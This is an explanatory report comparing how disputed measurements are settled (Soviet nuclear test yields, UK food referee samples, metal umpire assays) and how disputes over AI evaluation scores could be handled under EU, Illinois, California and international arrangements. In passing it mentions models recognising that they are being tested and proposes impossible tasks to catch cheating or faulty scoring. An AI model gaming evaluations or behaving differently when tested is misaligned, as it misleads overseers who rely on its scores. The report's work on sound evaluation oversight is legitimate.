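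Evernden and Marsh checked the correction against Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and lose little strength in the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P-wave yields were three to four times as large as the Rayleigh-wave yields. A correction of 0.2 was too small to remove the difference, but 0.45 made the two estimates for Kazakhstan agree. Even with the larger correction, the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh said this did not necessarily mean cheating, because a slight error in the formula or unusual rock around the bomb could explain it.

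American officials also misused the uncertainty in the estimates. They described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore have been as large as 300. But a government planning to cheat could not choose which way the error would go. As van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more.

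The uncertainty was also smaller than officials admitted. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, their combined uncertainty factor is:

F = K^(1/√Z)

Combining two methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2 improves the accuracy to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three improves it to 1.5. Even so, in June 1988 the head of the US arms control agency treated the weakness of US measurements as evidence against the Soviet Union. He told Congress that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as his reason for calling violations likely.

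Paine and van der Vink were both critics of the administration's policy, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But a 1988 finding by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also supports their criticism of the accusation. The Office found that the measurements of Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected if every test had been at or below 150 kilotons.

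### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with a technique called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock. An error of one metre in the distance between the holes changes the result by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

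The technique works only if the country being checked lets the other side's experts put a cable next to its bomb. In 1987 disagreement over verification was holding up ratification, and specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes their solution, which was to explode one bomb at each country's test site and have both sides measure both yields. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988.

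*Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) reports that both yields had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. Each country let the other use cables and seismic instruments at its site.

| Explosion | American result | Soviet result |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 17 August 1988 | 155 to 163 kilotons, by cable | 140 kilotons, from distant seismic stations |
| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, 14 September 1988 | 115 kilotons, by cable | 122 kilotons, by cable |

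These figures come from press reports, because the two governments kept the official results secret. Van der Vink and Paine took the Nevada figures from the *Washington Post* and the Soviet news agency TASS, and Sykes took the others from the *New York Times*.

At Semipalatinsk, the two sides used the same kind of instrument, and their results differed by only about 6%. The Nevada results embarrassed the United States. CORRTEX, the technique it had promoted, put an American test above the treaty limit, at 163 kilotons, while the seismic method it had called unreliable put the test below the limit. The State Department said the explosion was "in conformity" with the treaty, and it may well have been. The United States claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a true yield of about 125. But the United States had not given the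 Soviet Union the same benefit of the doubt, and TASS exploited this.

### What the experiment settled

In the experiment, both governments measured the yield of a Soviet explosion on site. Seismologists could then check the formula for Kazakhstan by comparing that yield with the signals recorded at distant stations. Before 1988, they had argued about the correction using indirect evidence. The two governments also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests at each site.

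A check on the formula also applies to old tests, because their seismic recordings still exist. Sykes worked out yields for 66 Soviet explosions by combining P waves with a second type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust. He put the uncertainty at a factor of about 1.14, so a 150-kiloton test would usually come out between about 130 and 170. He found a yield of 193 kilotons for the largest explosion at Shagan River, the part of the Kazakh site where the Soviet Union held its biggest tests under the treaty. That explosion took place in July 1973, before the limit existed. His estimates are strong evidence against the violations of 300 kilotons or more that American officials had warned about, although they cannot rule out a test of 160.

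The measurements also allowed the diplomats to finish a new protocol to the treaty, which the two governments signed in June 1990. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, it let each side place cables at the other's test site and use seismic stations inside the other's territory. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, 16 years after Nixon had signed it. The protocol entered into force in December, but the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American teams never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

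After the experiment, the US government softened its earlier charge against the Soviet Union but did not formally withdraw it. In February 1990 it stopped claiming "likely" violations and reported instead that "past evidence suggested" several tests had exceeded the limit. That wording leaves open the possibility that the evidence was wrong.

The two explosions also did not end the argument about which method was better. On the day of the second explosion, a US statement (Reagan Library, 1988) claimed that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective. The Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that seismic methods would be about as accurate if the test site were properly calibrated, and the experiment helped to calibrate it.

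A political argument about whether to ban nuclear tests altogether lay behind the technical one. CORRTEX cannot detect secret tests, because the testing country must let inspectors lay a cable beside the explosion. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that opponents of a complete ban saw this as an advantage, because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a ban. More accurate yield measurements could not persuade people who objected to the ban itself.

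### Disputed food samples

In the United Kingdom, a food company that disagrees with an official laboratory's result can have the sample tested by the Government Chemist, who works from the laboratory company LGC. The Government Chemist acts as a referee, whose result is meant to settle a difference between those of two other laboratories. Local authorities, port health authorities and food traders can submit samples, according to the Government Chemist. The Food Safety Act 1990 and the Agriculture Act 1970, which covers animal feed, provide the legal basis.

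The procedure depends on the inspector dividing the sample at the start. Food Safety News' *Government chemist sees cases reduce because of pandemic* (2021) explains that the inspector normally divides a formal sample into three parts, on the same principle as the OPCW's split samples. The first goes to the authority's own analyst, and the second to the company, which has the right to have it tested. The third stays in reserve, and the Government Chemist analyses it if the first two results conflict.

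Walker, in *Referee Update*, sets out the usual steps:

1. The Government Chemist's team decides whether to accept the case, checks the legislation and chooses a method.
2. It tests the method, using reference materials and samples to which it has added a known amount of the substance.
3. It makes repeated measurements in a three-by-three pattern, with a witness, and uses a second technique if possible.
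4. Statisticians review the results, and someone else checks the data independently.
5. All the parties receive the report.

This takes far more work than a routine test and is practical only because disputes are rare. The report is evidence of what was in the sample, but if the case goes to court, a judge or magistrate still decides whether anyone broke the law.

FoodNavigator's *Illegal dyes and jelly mini-cups back on Government Chemist radar* (2016) reports that the Government Chemist took 16 referee cases in 2014 and 14 in 2015. The number fell to seven in twelve months during the pandemic. Government Chemist's *GC Review 2021* then describes a sharp rise, with many similar cases about genetically modified products. The number fell in 2023, but the Government Chemist reported another increase in 2024 and linked it partly to local authorities taking more samples.

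The referee upholds the official result in 75% to 85% of these cases, according to FoodNavigator. At 14 to 16 cases a year, that means two to four official results are overturned annually. Official laboratories are probably wrong much less often than that overall, because a trader has little reason to refer a result that looks correct. But the overturned results show that the referee is willing to disagree with the authorities, and companies would otherwise have no reason to use the procedure.

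Another test cannot correct a poorly chosen sample, as with Lowland's bottle of river water. Some of the disputes involve aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds. These poisons are often concentrated in a few bad nuts, so an inspector who scoops up two of them can get a high reading from a mostly clean shipment. If the inspector grinds and mixes the sample before dividing it, the referee will confirm that reading.

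### Umpire assays

Mines sell much of their metal as concentrate, which is crushed ore with most of the waste rock removed. The buyer pays for the metal in it, so both sides measure, or assay, the metal content. *Variances in metal accounting*, from the London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), describes the usual terms. The two sides split one sample, analyse it separately and exchange results on a date set in advance. The shipper is entitled to watch the buyer weigh and sample the material.

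The contract sets a tolerance called a splitting limit. If the results differ by no more than the limit, the price depends on their average. If they differ by more, the parties can negotiate or send a reserved portion to a third laboratory, called the umpire. One contract in Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts* allows a difference of 0.5 percentage points for zinc and 30 grams per dry tonne for silver.

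Suppose the seller finds 28.4% metal and the buyer 27.9%, and the splitting limit is 0.3 points. On a shipment of 1,000 dry tonnes, the 0.5-point difference is five tonnes of metal, worth $15,000 at $3,000 a tonne. The difference exceeds the limit, so the umpire tests the reserved portion and finds 28.2%.

The final figure depends on the contract. Datamine's *Enter Assay Rules for a Set of Contract Terms*, a guide to software for mining companies, lists about ten possible rules. Under one, the parties use the middle of the three results. Under another, they average the umpire's result with whichever party's result is closer to it. The two rules differ whether the umpire's result falls between the parties' results or outside them:

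| Umpire's result | Middle result | Average of umpire and closer party |
|---|---|---|
| 28.2% | 28.2% | 28.3% |
| 28.6% | 28.4% | 28.5% |

In the first case, the buyer pays for the umpire because its result was 0.3 points from the umpire's, while the seller's was only 0.2 points away. Several contracts collected by Law Insider use this rule. If the umpire had found 28.15%, halfway between the two results, the buyer and seller would have shared the cost.

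These rules make exaggeration unprofitable. Suppose the seller reports 29.0% instead of 28.4%. Under the middle-result rule, the final figure is still 28.2%, but the seller now pays for the umpire. Under the averaging rule, the buyer's 27.9% is now the closer result, so the final figure falls from 28.3% to 28.05% and the seller gets credit for two and a half fewer tonnes of metal.

Small exaggerations within the splitting limit are harder to stop. A seller who measured 28.0% and knew the buyer had found 27.9% could report 28.2%, raising the average from 27.95% to 28.05% without bringing in an umpire. So the parties exchange their results at the same time. Sabin Metal Corporation, a precious-metals refiner, does this with its customers and sets aside umpire and reserve samples before any testing.

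Contracts also deal with delay and conflicts of interest. Under the contract with the zinc and silver limits, a party that does not respond within 15 days is bound by the other side's result, except in cases of fraud or obvious error. New START had no such rule when Russia stopped attending its commission. A clause in Law Insider's *Designation of Umpire Sample Clauses* bars a laboratory from acting as umpire if it has already sampled or analysed the material for either side. That rule would have excluded the two experts in the WTO hormones dispute who had worked on the evaluation that Europe was criticizing.

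The weakest part of the system is often the splitting limit. Dave Murray, of the refiner Asahi, complains that companies usually bargain over the limit with little regard to how precisely their laboratories can measure. If each laboratory's results typically vary by 0.15 points (one standard deviation), the difference between two honest results has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2, or about 0.21 points. With a limit of 0.3 points, the parties will then pay an umpire for about one shipment in six because of chance alone. If the laboratories improve to 0.1 points, this falls to about one shipment in 30.

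### Conditions for measuring again

Food inspectors and metal traders can easily reopen a dispute because they keep part of the original material. The United States and the Soviet Union could not keep part of a nuclear explosion, so they had to set off new ones. They could apply the results to earlier tests only because the rock had not changed and the seismic recordings had survived. An AI laboratory could keep an exact copy of the model it tested, which is closer to the food inspector's position, but the copy would be of limited use unless the laboratory also kept the test harness and settings.

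The parties also need to agree on a method in some detail. One of the metal contracts specifies how laboratories must correct a gold assay for metal lost in the process. For the Trident covers, the Americans and Russians agreed on a device, an average and a margin of 3 centimetres. In the yield dispute, the two governments had not agreed on how to correct for the rock. Until 1988 one of them chose the correction alone, and its choice made the other look guilty.

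Finally, the parties have to accept the result before they know what it is. A metal trader does this by signing the contract, and the law imposes the procedure on a British food company. The two superpowers agreed to measure together, but they never agreed that the result would decide whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty in earlier years, so the American government could change the wording of its accusation without saying whether it had been wrong. Parties can also accept a result in advance more easily when little depends on it. A seller who loses a few tonnes of metal on one shipment may gain them back on the next, but a government found to have cheated on a nuclear treaty has no similar chance to make up the loss.

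## Who could rule on a disputed AI evaluation today?

A metal trader can send a disputed sample to an umpire because the contract provides for one. The EU's AI Act, the audit laws of Illinois and California, and the White House Accord of September 2026 do not provide for an umpire. If a developer rejects a tester's result, whoever enforces the rule decides the dispute. That may be the European Commission, a judge or a committee of the developer's own board. The EU comes closest to offering a neutral ruling, because a developer can challenge the Commission in a court that may appoint its own experts.

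### The European Commission's evaluations

The AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate such a model if the provider's documents are not enough to tell whether it has met its obligations. The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. In either case, it must first consult a board of member states' representatives.

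A scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission an alert about a model. Under Article 68 of the Act, the Commission selects the panel's members, who must have expertise in AI and be independent of AI providers. The panel can advise and warn, but it has no power to settle a dispute over a test result.

Under the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and the computers that run it, up to the level the provider's own employees have. This removes one common cause of differing scores, since the provider cannot limit testers to a version with its safeguards switched on.

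The Commission can run the tests itself or appoint outside experts from a standing list, through a contract, or directly from the scientific panel. The provider has no say in the choice, whereas a WTO panel must consult both parties about its experts. The provider can later object that an expert is unqualified or not independent, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on the provider's evidence only if that evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the objection. In the WTO dispute over hormones in beef, justifiable doubts about two experts' independence were enough for an objection to succeed.

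A similar problem could arise in the EU, where a member of the scientific panel might help write an alert about a model and then join the team that tests it. The rules on independence cover an expert's links with AI companies and any earlier work as an evaluator for the Commission, but they do not mention work on the alert.

### From a score to a fine

Suppose a provider reports that its model completed 46% of a set of computer break-in tasks, and the AI Office measures 55%. The higher score would not violate the AI Act, which sets no maximum. But the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, so the 55% could be evidence that the provider had underestimated the danger or installed weak safeguards. The Commission would still have to show that the provider had failed to meet an obligation.

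According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to its model, so blocking a test is not a safe way to avoid an unwelcome score.

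Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. In the annexes, a provider could include its own test results, the harness it used and an analysis of why the scores differ. The implementing regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, so the provider's engineers may never get to question the people who ran the Commission's test.

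In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an infringement on first appearances (prima facie). According to SpringLex, a website that reproduces EU legislation, model providers also have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. That article normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts, but in an urgent case the authority may act first and hear the company afterwards. A provider could therefore lose weeks of sales over a score before it has had a chance to dispute it.

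The two sides can also settle, because the AI Act lets a provider offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. The provider might agree to strengthen its safeguards without accepting that the true score was 55%, much as Upland and Lowland could agree on daily sampling without agreeing about the 212 milligrams.

### What the provider can see

A provider needs the testers' records to find out why the scores differ, and it may have none of its own. The Commission can make it switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, to the extent needed to protect the test. This is reasonable because a provider that saw the questions could train its next model on them. But it leaves the provider worse off than a state under OPCW inspection, which keeps a portion of every sample.

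After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can ask for the Commission's file. It then gets every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full documents, but they must not share them with the provider's staff. The staff, who know the model best, therefore have to explain a disputed result without seeing all the evidence.

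The right to see the file does not extend to the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The regulation does not specify whether the harness code and the transcripts of the model's answers count as internal. The answer could decide many disputes over scores. The safety institutes needed these materials to explain Singapore's low mathematics score.

### Can a provider demand a second evaluation?

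A provider has no right to a second evaluation under the EU rules. It can ask for one in its written reply, but the Commission can refuse. The implementing regulation also does not require anyone to keep a copy of the model as the Commission tested it. If the provider updates the model during the dispute, a later test may measure a different version of the model.

The nearest thing to a right of re-examination is a provider's ability to ask the Commission to reassess a model it has designated as having systemic risk. The model's score on capability tests is one of the criteria for designation. The provider must wait six months after the decision and give reasons that have arisen since then. A complaint that the original test was badly run would probably not qualify, and the Commission may decline even a request that does.

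A provider that still disagrees can go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. It normally has two months to challenge a decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. It can appeal to the higher court only on points of law, so the General Court's findings of fact are final. The General Court can cancel the decision and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

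EU courts leave the Commission some room for judgement on complex economic and technical questions, so the judges would not simply choose the more convincing score. In the *Tetra Laval* merger case of 2005, the Court of Justice said that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it supports the conclusion. This is close to the standard the WTO's Appellate Body set in the hormones dispute. A test with broken tasks or a faulty scoring program might well fail these checks. A challenge would be harder to win if the provider merely preferred another reasonable harness.

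The court can also commission its own expert report, and it could ask the expert to run the model again. It seldom appoints experts, but their findings can greatly affect its ruling. In 1984 the Commission found that wood pulp producers had colluded on prices, based partly on evidence that their prices moved together. The Court of Justice appointed experts, who concluded that the normal working of the market was a more plausible explanation. In 1993 the court annulled the main finding of collusion.

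That ruling came more than eight years after the Commission's decision. Developers often replace a model within months, so a judgment on an AI evaluation could arrive long after people had stopped using the model. The judgment would still affect the fine and how the Commission ran later tests.

The procedure's detailed rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. By December 2026, a contested evaluation would hardly have had time to go through the Commission, let alone the courts.

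### Audits in Illinois and California

Two American states have passed laws on AI audits, but neither requires audits yet. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a safety framework and will have to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law. California's law regulates the auditors and was enacted on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

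| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| What the law requires | A yearly audit of each large developer | Registration of anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer |
| Developer's right to contest a finding | None stated | None stated |
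| Who can act on a violation | The Attorney General, in court | A state agency, which can remove an auditor from the register |

Under both laws, an auditor mainly examines whether a developer followed its own procedures and the law, so a typical dispute would be about a method or a compliance judgement. Suppose an Illinois developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that completes more than half of a set of break-in tasks. The developer measures 46% and adds no extra safeguards. The auditor decides that the test harness was too weak to meet the framework's testing standards, and reports a material deviation.

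The auditor must include "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale", so the developer may get its side recorded. But the auditor writes the report, and the law doesn't require the auditor to accept corrections or attach a reply. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. It cannot redact a conclusion merely because it disagrees.

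The developer can publish its own account of the dispute. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, but the law protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. It could also pay for a second audit, but it would still have to publish the first.

A bad audit carries no automatic penalty in Illinois. The Attorney General would have to sue the developer for failing to follow its framework, and a judge would weigh the auditor's report along with the developer's evidence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company earning $500 million a year, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, so damage to its reputation may hurt it more than the fine. The law also lets a state agency impose penalties after a hearing, but only for problems with the separate disclosure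 statement that developers must file from 2027.

If the Attorney General decides not to sue, nobody rules on the disagreement. The auditor's conclusion stays on the developer's website, alongside any comment the developer has added.

In California, a developer would have better evidence for disputing a result. The auditor must provide the results with the documents needed to support them, describe any important gaps in the evidence, and keep the records for ten years. Auditors must not assess their own work, and nobody may audit a company where they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

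Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The state agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The law provides no procedure for a developer to dispute an audit.

A developer that disagrees with an auditor's findings might accuse the auditor of misconduct. The law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, so the developer could argue that the auditor ignored them. Even if the agency agreed, the law does not authorise it to change the auditor's findings. When the auditor is a licensed accountant, the complaint goes to the California Board of Accountancy, whose existing powers concern the accountant's conduct.

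CIO Dive describes another California bill, SB 813, that sets out how outside verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. Together the two measures would give developers more choice of evaluator, which is useful before a test but may tempt a developer to look for a more favourable opinion afterwards.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, and to set up an internal team and hire an independent auditor or evaluator, both to check that the monitoring works.

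Under the fourth promise, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will have an independent committee of its board that receives the auditors' reports and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated". If the company's engineers dispute a result by saying the evaluator's test was faulty, the committee will have to decide whether there is an issue to fix. Its members would be directors of the company, even if they are independent of its managers.

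The Accord does not specify how the committee should decide, whether it must consult another expert, or whether the public will learn of the disagreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they may eventually write rules for such disagreements.

American financial law has a rule that could serve as a model. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a listed company is responsible for resolving disagreements between managers and the auditor about financial reporting. The committee also hires and pays the auditor, which makes it harder for managers to dismiss one who gives them bad news. The Accord gives oversight to the board committee but does not say who hires the evaluator.

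The federal government is also reviewing models itself. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that led to a voluntary framework for these reviews. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked him in September to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may reply to the government's findings or ask for another test.

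### Contracts with outside evaluators

Until audits become compulsory, most outside testing of unreleased models depends on an agreement between the developer and the evaluator. The developer controls access, so it can set conditions. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. METR said this was because it had received sensitive information, and that the other reports on its website had not been subject to the same requirement.

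It is reasonable for a developer to check a draft for trade secrets and factual errors, and the OPCW sends laboratory results from a challenge inspection to governments in a confidential form for similar reasons. A right of approval is much stronger, because it lets the developer block publication. METR's disclosure at least lets readers take this into account. A contract could instead give the developer a fixed time to comment and require the evaluator to publish those comments with the report, as the test ban treaty does for an inspected state.

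Evaluators don't need such an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an unfavourable evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of such a model can publish a reply or run its own tests, but it has no contract to enforce. OpenAI could do little more when it objected to its ARC-AGI-3 score.

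### Disputes between states

Governments have written much less about settling disputes over AI tests than disputes over missiles. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties that disagree about how to interpret or apply it are to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice, including the conference of all the parties. The convention sets no limits on a model's capabilities and provides no laboratory or expert panel to examine a contested result. The parties can therefore go on disagreeing, much as each side could in New START's commission.

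Some proposals for stricter agreements do not rely on evaluation scores. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement that would limit the computing power used to train models. Inspectors would have to verify chips and the number of operations they performed. Those figures can also be disputed, but they do not depend on a harness or on whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

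A WTO panel might have to consider an AI evaluation even without an AI treaty. If the EU kept an American model off its market because of a test result, the United States could complain that the EU had broken its commitments on trade in services, though the developer could not bring the case itself. The EU would probably rely on the exceptions for public order or security, and the panel could consult technical experts about the evaluation.

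The panel would rule on whether the restriction was lawful, and might not need to decide whether 46% or 55% was the right score. Its ruling might also never take effect, because the losing government could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

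## How could a dispute body for AI evaluation scores be built from these models?

The last column of this table describes the UK's Government Chemist, the referee for disputed food samples.

| | New START commission | CTBT Executive Council | OPCW | WTO panel | Referee laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Delegations of the two parties | 51 elected member states | 41 elected member states on its Executive Council; designated laboratories test samples | Usually three people from outside the disputing countries, who can consult experts | One laboratory that neither side controls |
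| Who can start a case | Either party | Any member state | Any member state | Any member government | The food business, the authority or a court |
| First deadline | A session within a set time of a request | 48 hours to answer a question; 96 hours to vote on an inspection | 10 days to answer a question; 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection | 60 days of talks | Varies by case; a result usually takes a couple of weeks or more |
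| Decision rule | Both must agree | 30 votes to start an inspection; 34 to find a violation | A challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it; other matters of substance need 28 votes | The panel rules; members adopt its report unless all of them object | The laboratory reports its own result |
| Binding force | Only what both sides accepted | Members would have to admit inspectors | Members must admit inspectors and can lose their rights | Binding once adopted, but an appeal now blocks adoption | Evidence for a court, which decides whether anyone broke the law |
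| Record | Eight published agreements; ended in February 2026 | Has never met | No challenge inspections; one member suspended, from 2021 to 2026 | At least 13 disputes with scientific experts by 2012; later ones took years | 16 cases in 2014; upholds 75% to 85% of official results |

Only the referee laboratory, the Government Chemist, handles disputes routinely. Its 2024 cases included a pesticide in frozen okra and mould toxins in rice. The two treaty councils reserve their strongest powers for crises, and there are some that no government has yet used. A body for AI scores should take small disputes from the start, so that its staff have some practice before a billion-dollar release depends on their work.

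Suppose twenty states agree that developers must add safeguards before releasing any model that completes more than 50% of a set of computer break-in tasks. Only states are parties to the agreement, so each one is responsible for the developers on its territory.

Putting a number in an agreement prevents some arguments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that numerical caps pre-empt disputes over what words mean. It cites the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent, but that limit led to more than ten years of argument about how to measure the yield. The draft caps the computing power used in training, because nobody can confidently predict, before a model exists, what it will be able to do. Limiting which models can be released avoids the need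 for that prediction, but states then have to agree on how to test the finished model.

### Delegations, experts or a referee

Delegations work well when both sides want to end the dispute. They can meet in private, trade concessions and change a technical rule quickly. Governments also accept this arrangement easily because nobody can outvote them.

The drawback is that either side can block a decision, and the effect depends on whether the disputed activity can continue in the meantime. Under New START, a government could go on deploying a disputed weapon while the two sides argued. The draft AI treaty, by contrast, would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for training runs above 10²² computing operations, so a disagreement would stop the run.

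Independent experts can tell a government that its test was badly designed, which the other side's delegation can't do credibly. They are the best choice for disputes about method, such as whether a harness that stops after 30 minutes is a fair test of a task that takes a skilled person two days. Choosing them takes time, though, and AI researchers have no special skill in interpreting treaties.

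A referee evaluator would be a laboratory that reruns the test and reports a score. This is the fastest option, and the result is hard to dismiss as political if both sides accepted the laboratory beforehand. But the agreement must already specify how to run the test, because a referee with two rival harnesses and no rule for choosing between them will produce two scores.

The body could have a referee establish the finding, a small expert panel handle questions of method, and the member states' delegations judge compliance and change the rules.

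Somebody must also pay for the referee. The Government Chemist usually charges £250 plus tax for a food case. It says this is typically 5% of the cost, and public money covers most of the rest if the case is in the public interest. In the metal trade, the party whose result is further from the umpire's often pays. A public subsidy would suit AI better at first, because a small state might otherwise be unable to afford a dispute with a rich developer.

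### Excluding people who built or ran the test

In the WTO hormones dispute, two experts had to assess criticism of evaluations they had worked on. To avoid this conflict of interest, an AI dispute body should exclude anyone who wrote the disputed tasks, built either harness, ran the test, marked the results or helped to write the complaint. They could still give evidence, so the body would not lose their knowledge.

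Other candidates may have a financial interest in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced models hold equity in the companies that develop them. It recommends several measures from established auditing:

- public registers of conflicts of interest
- cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit
- limits on the other services an auditor may sell to those companies

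*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. The political ones would matter more in a dispute between states. The body could exclude citizens of the disputing states, as the test ban treaty does for inspection teams, but this would not exclude citizens of their close allies.

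An evaluator may also depend on a developer for computing power or access to models. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their findings, be able to run and repeat tests, and belong to an institution that can continue the work. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that control over a test's design alone never gave evaluators more than partial independence. Only Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa also fully controlled their funding and computing resources, and only these two were highly independent.

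Twelve cases is a small sample, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from how they defined independence. Even so, a referee that ran its tests on free credits from a developer could lose those credits after an unwelcome finding. The agreement should therefore give the referee its own budget and a legal right of access to the models.

Strict exclusion rules could leave the body with very few evaluators. In the third joint exercise of the AI safety institutes, at least six of the network's ten members ran models. In a dispute over a score from that exercise, excluding those members would have left at most four. Two of the four, Canada and Kenya, have no record of running a model in any of the three exercises.

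This is a serious objection, but the shortage of referees need not be permanent. An institute excluded from one case could act as referee in another. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in joint testing have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. This would also train future referees. Before joining the list of referees, each candidate could be required to reproduce the known score of an openly available model, as a proficiency test like the OPCW's. In the first few years, the body might still have to appoint someone with a past connection to one side and disclose that connection.

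### Rerunning the test or reviewing the reasoning

Under the WTO's standard of review, reviewers judge whether an assessment is coherent and respectable rather than whether it is correct. Applying this standard to AI scores would take few resources and would not require access to the model. It would also be fair when two competent laboratories had chosen different harnesses for good reasons. But it could leave a wrong score in place if the report behind it looked careful.

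Reviewing the records is still a good first step because it may make a rerun unnecessary. FoodNavigator's *Majority of technical appeal results upheld* (2015) reports that the Government Chemist traced food disputes to incorrect calculations, poor use of measurement uncertainty and too much trust in instruments' "black box" algorithms. AI testers can make similar mistakes, and another expert can often find them in the logs without running the model.

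The body should ask whether there is a dispute before anyone reads the logs. This is the first question in Hancock's list of typical steps in *Review of Referee Cases*. If the two scores differ by less than the agreed tolerance, the case can end there.

A rerun may not reproduce the first result, because scores can vary by chance and a task may use outside software that has since changed. The rerun could then add a third disputed score instead of settling the dispute.

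The referee should first try to reproduce each party's score with that party's own harness. If the referee can reproduce both scores, the difference probably comes from the harnesses. If it can't reproduce one of them, the party that reported that score should have to explain why before anyone relies on it.

A referee for AI scores could adapt the Government Chemist's checks on a food sample:

| In the food laboratory | In an AI test |
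|---|---|
| Three measurements on each of three days | Several complete runs on different days |
| Clean material | Impossible tasks, where a pass suggests cheating or faulty scoring |
| Clean material with a known amount of the suspected poison added | Transcripts with known mistakes, to check whether the markers notice them |
| Certified reference material | An open model whose score many laboratories have confirmed |

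The referee must also be free to report that the evidence is insufficient. Food Safety News' *GMOs and mycotoxins on Government Chemist's radar* (2023) describes a dispute over whether a vitamin C product contained liposomes (tiny fatty capsules). The Government Chemist assessed both sides' data and found that the laboratories had prepared the sample carelessly. Neither the complainant nor the company had proved its case about whether the product contained liposomes.

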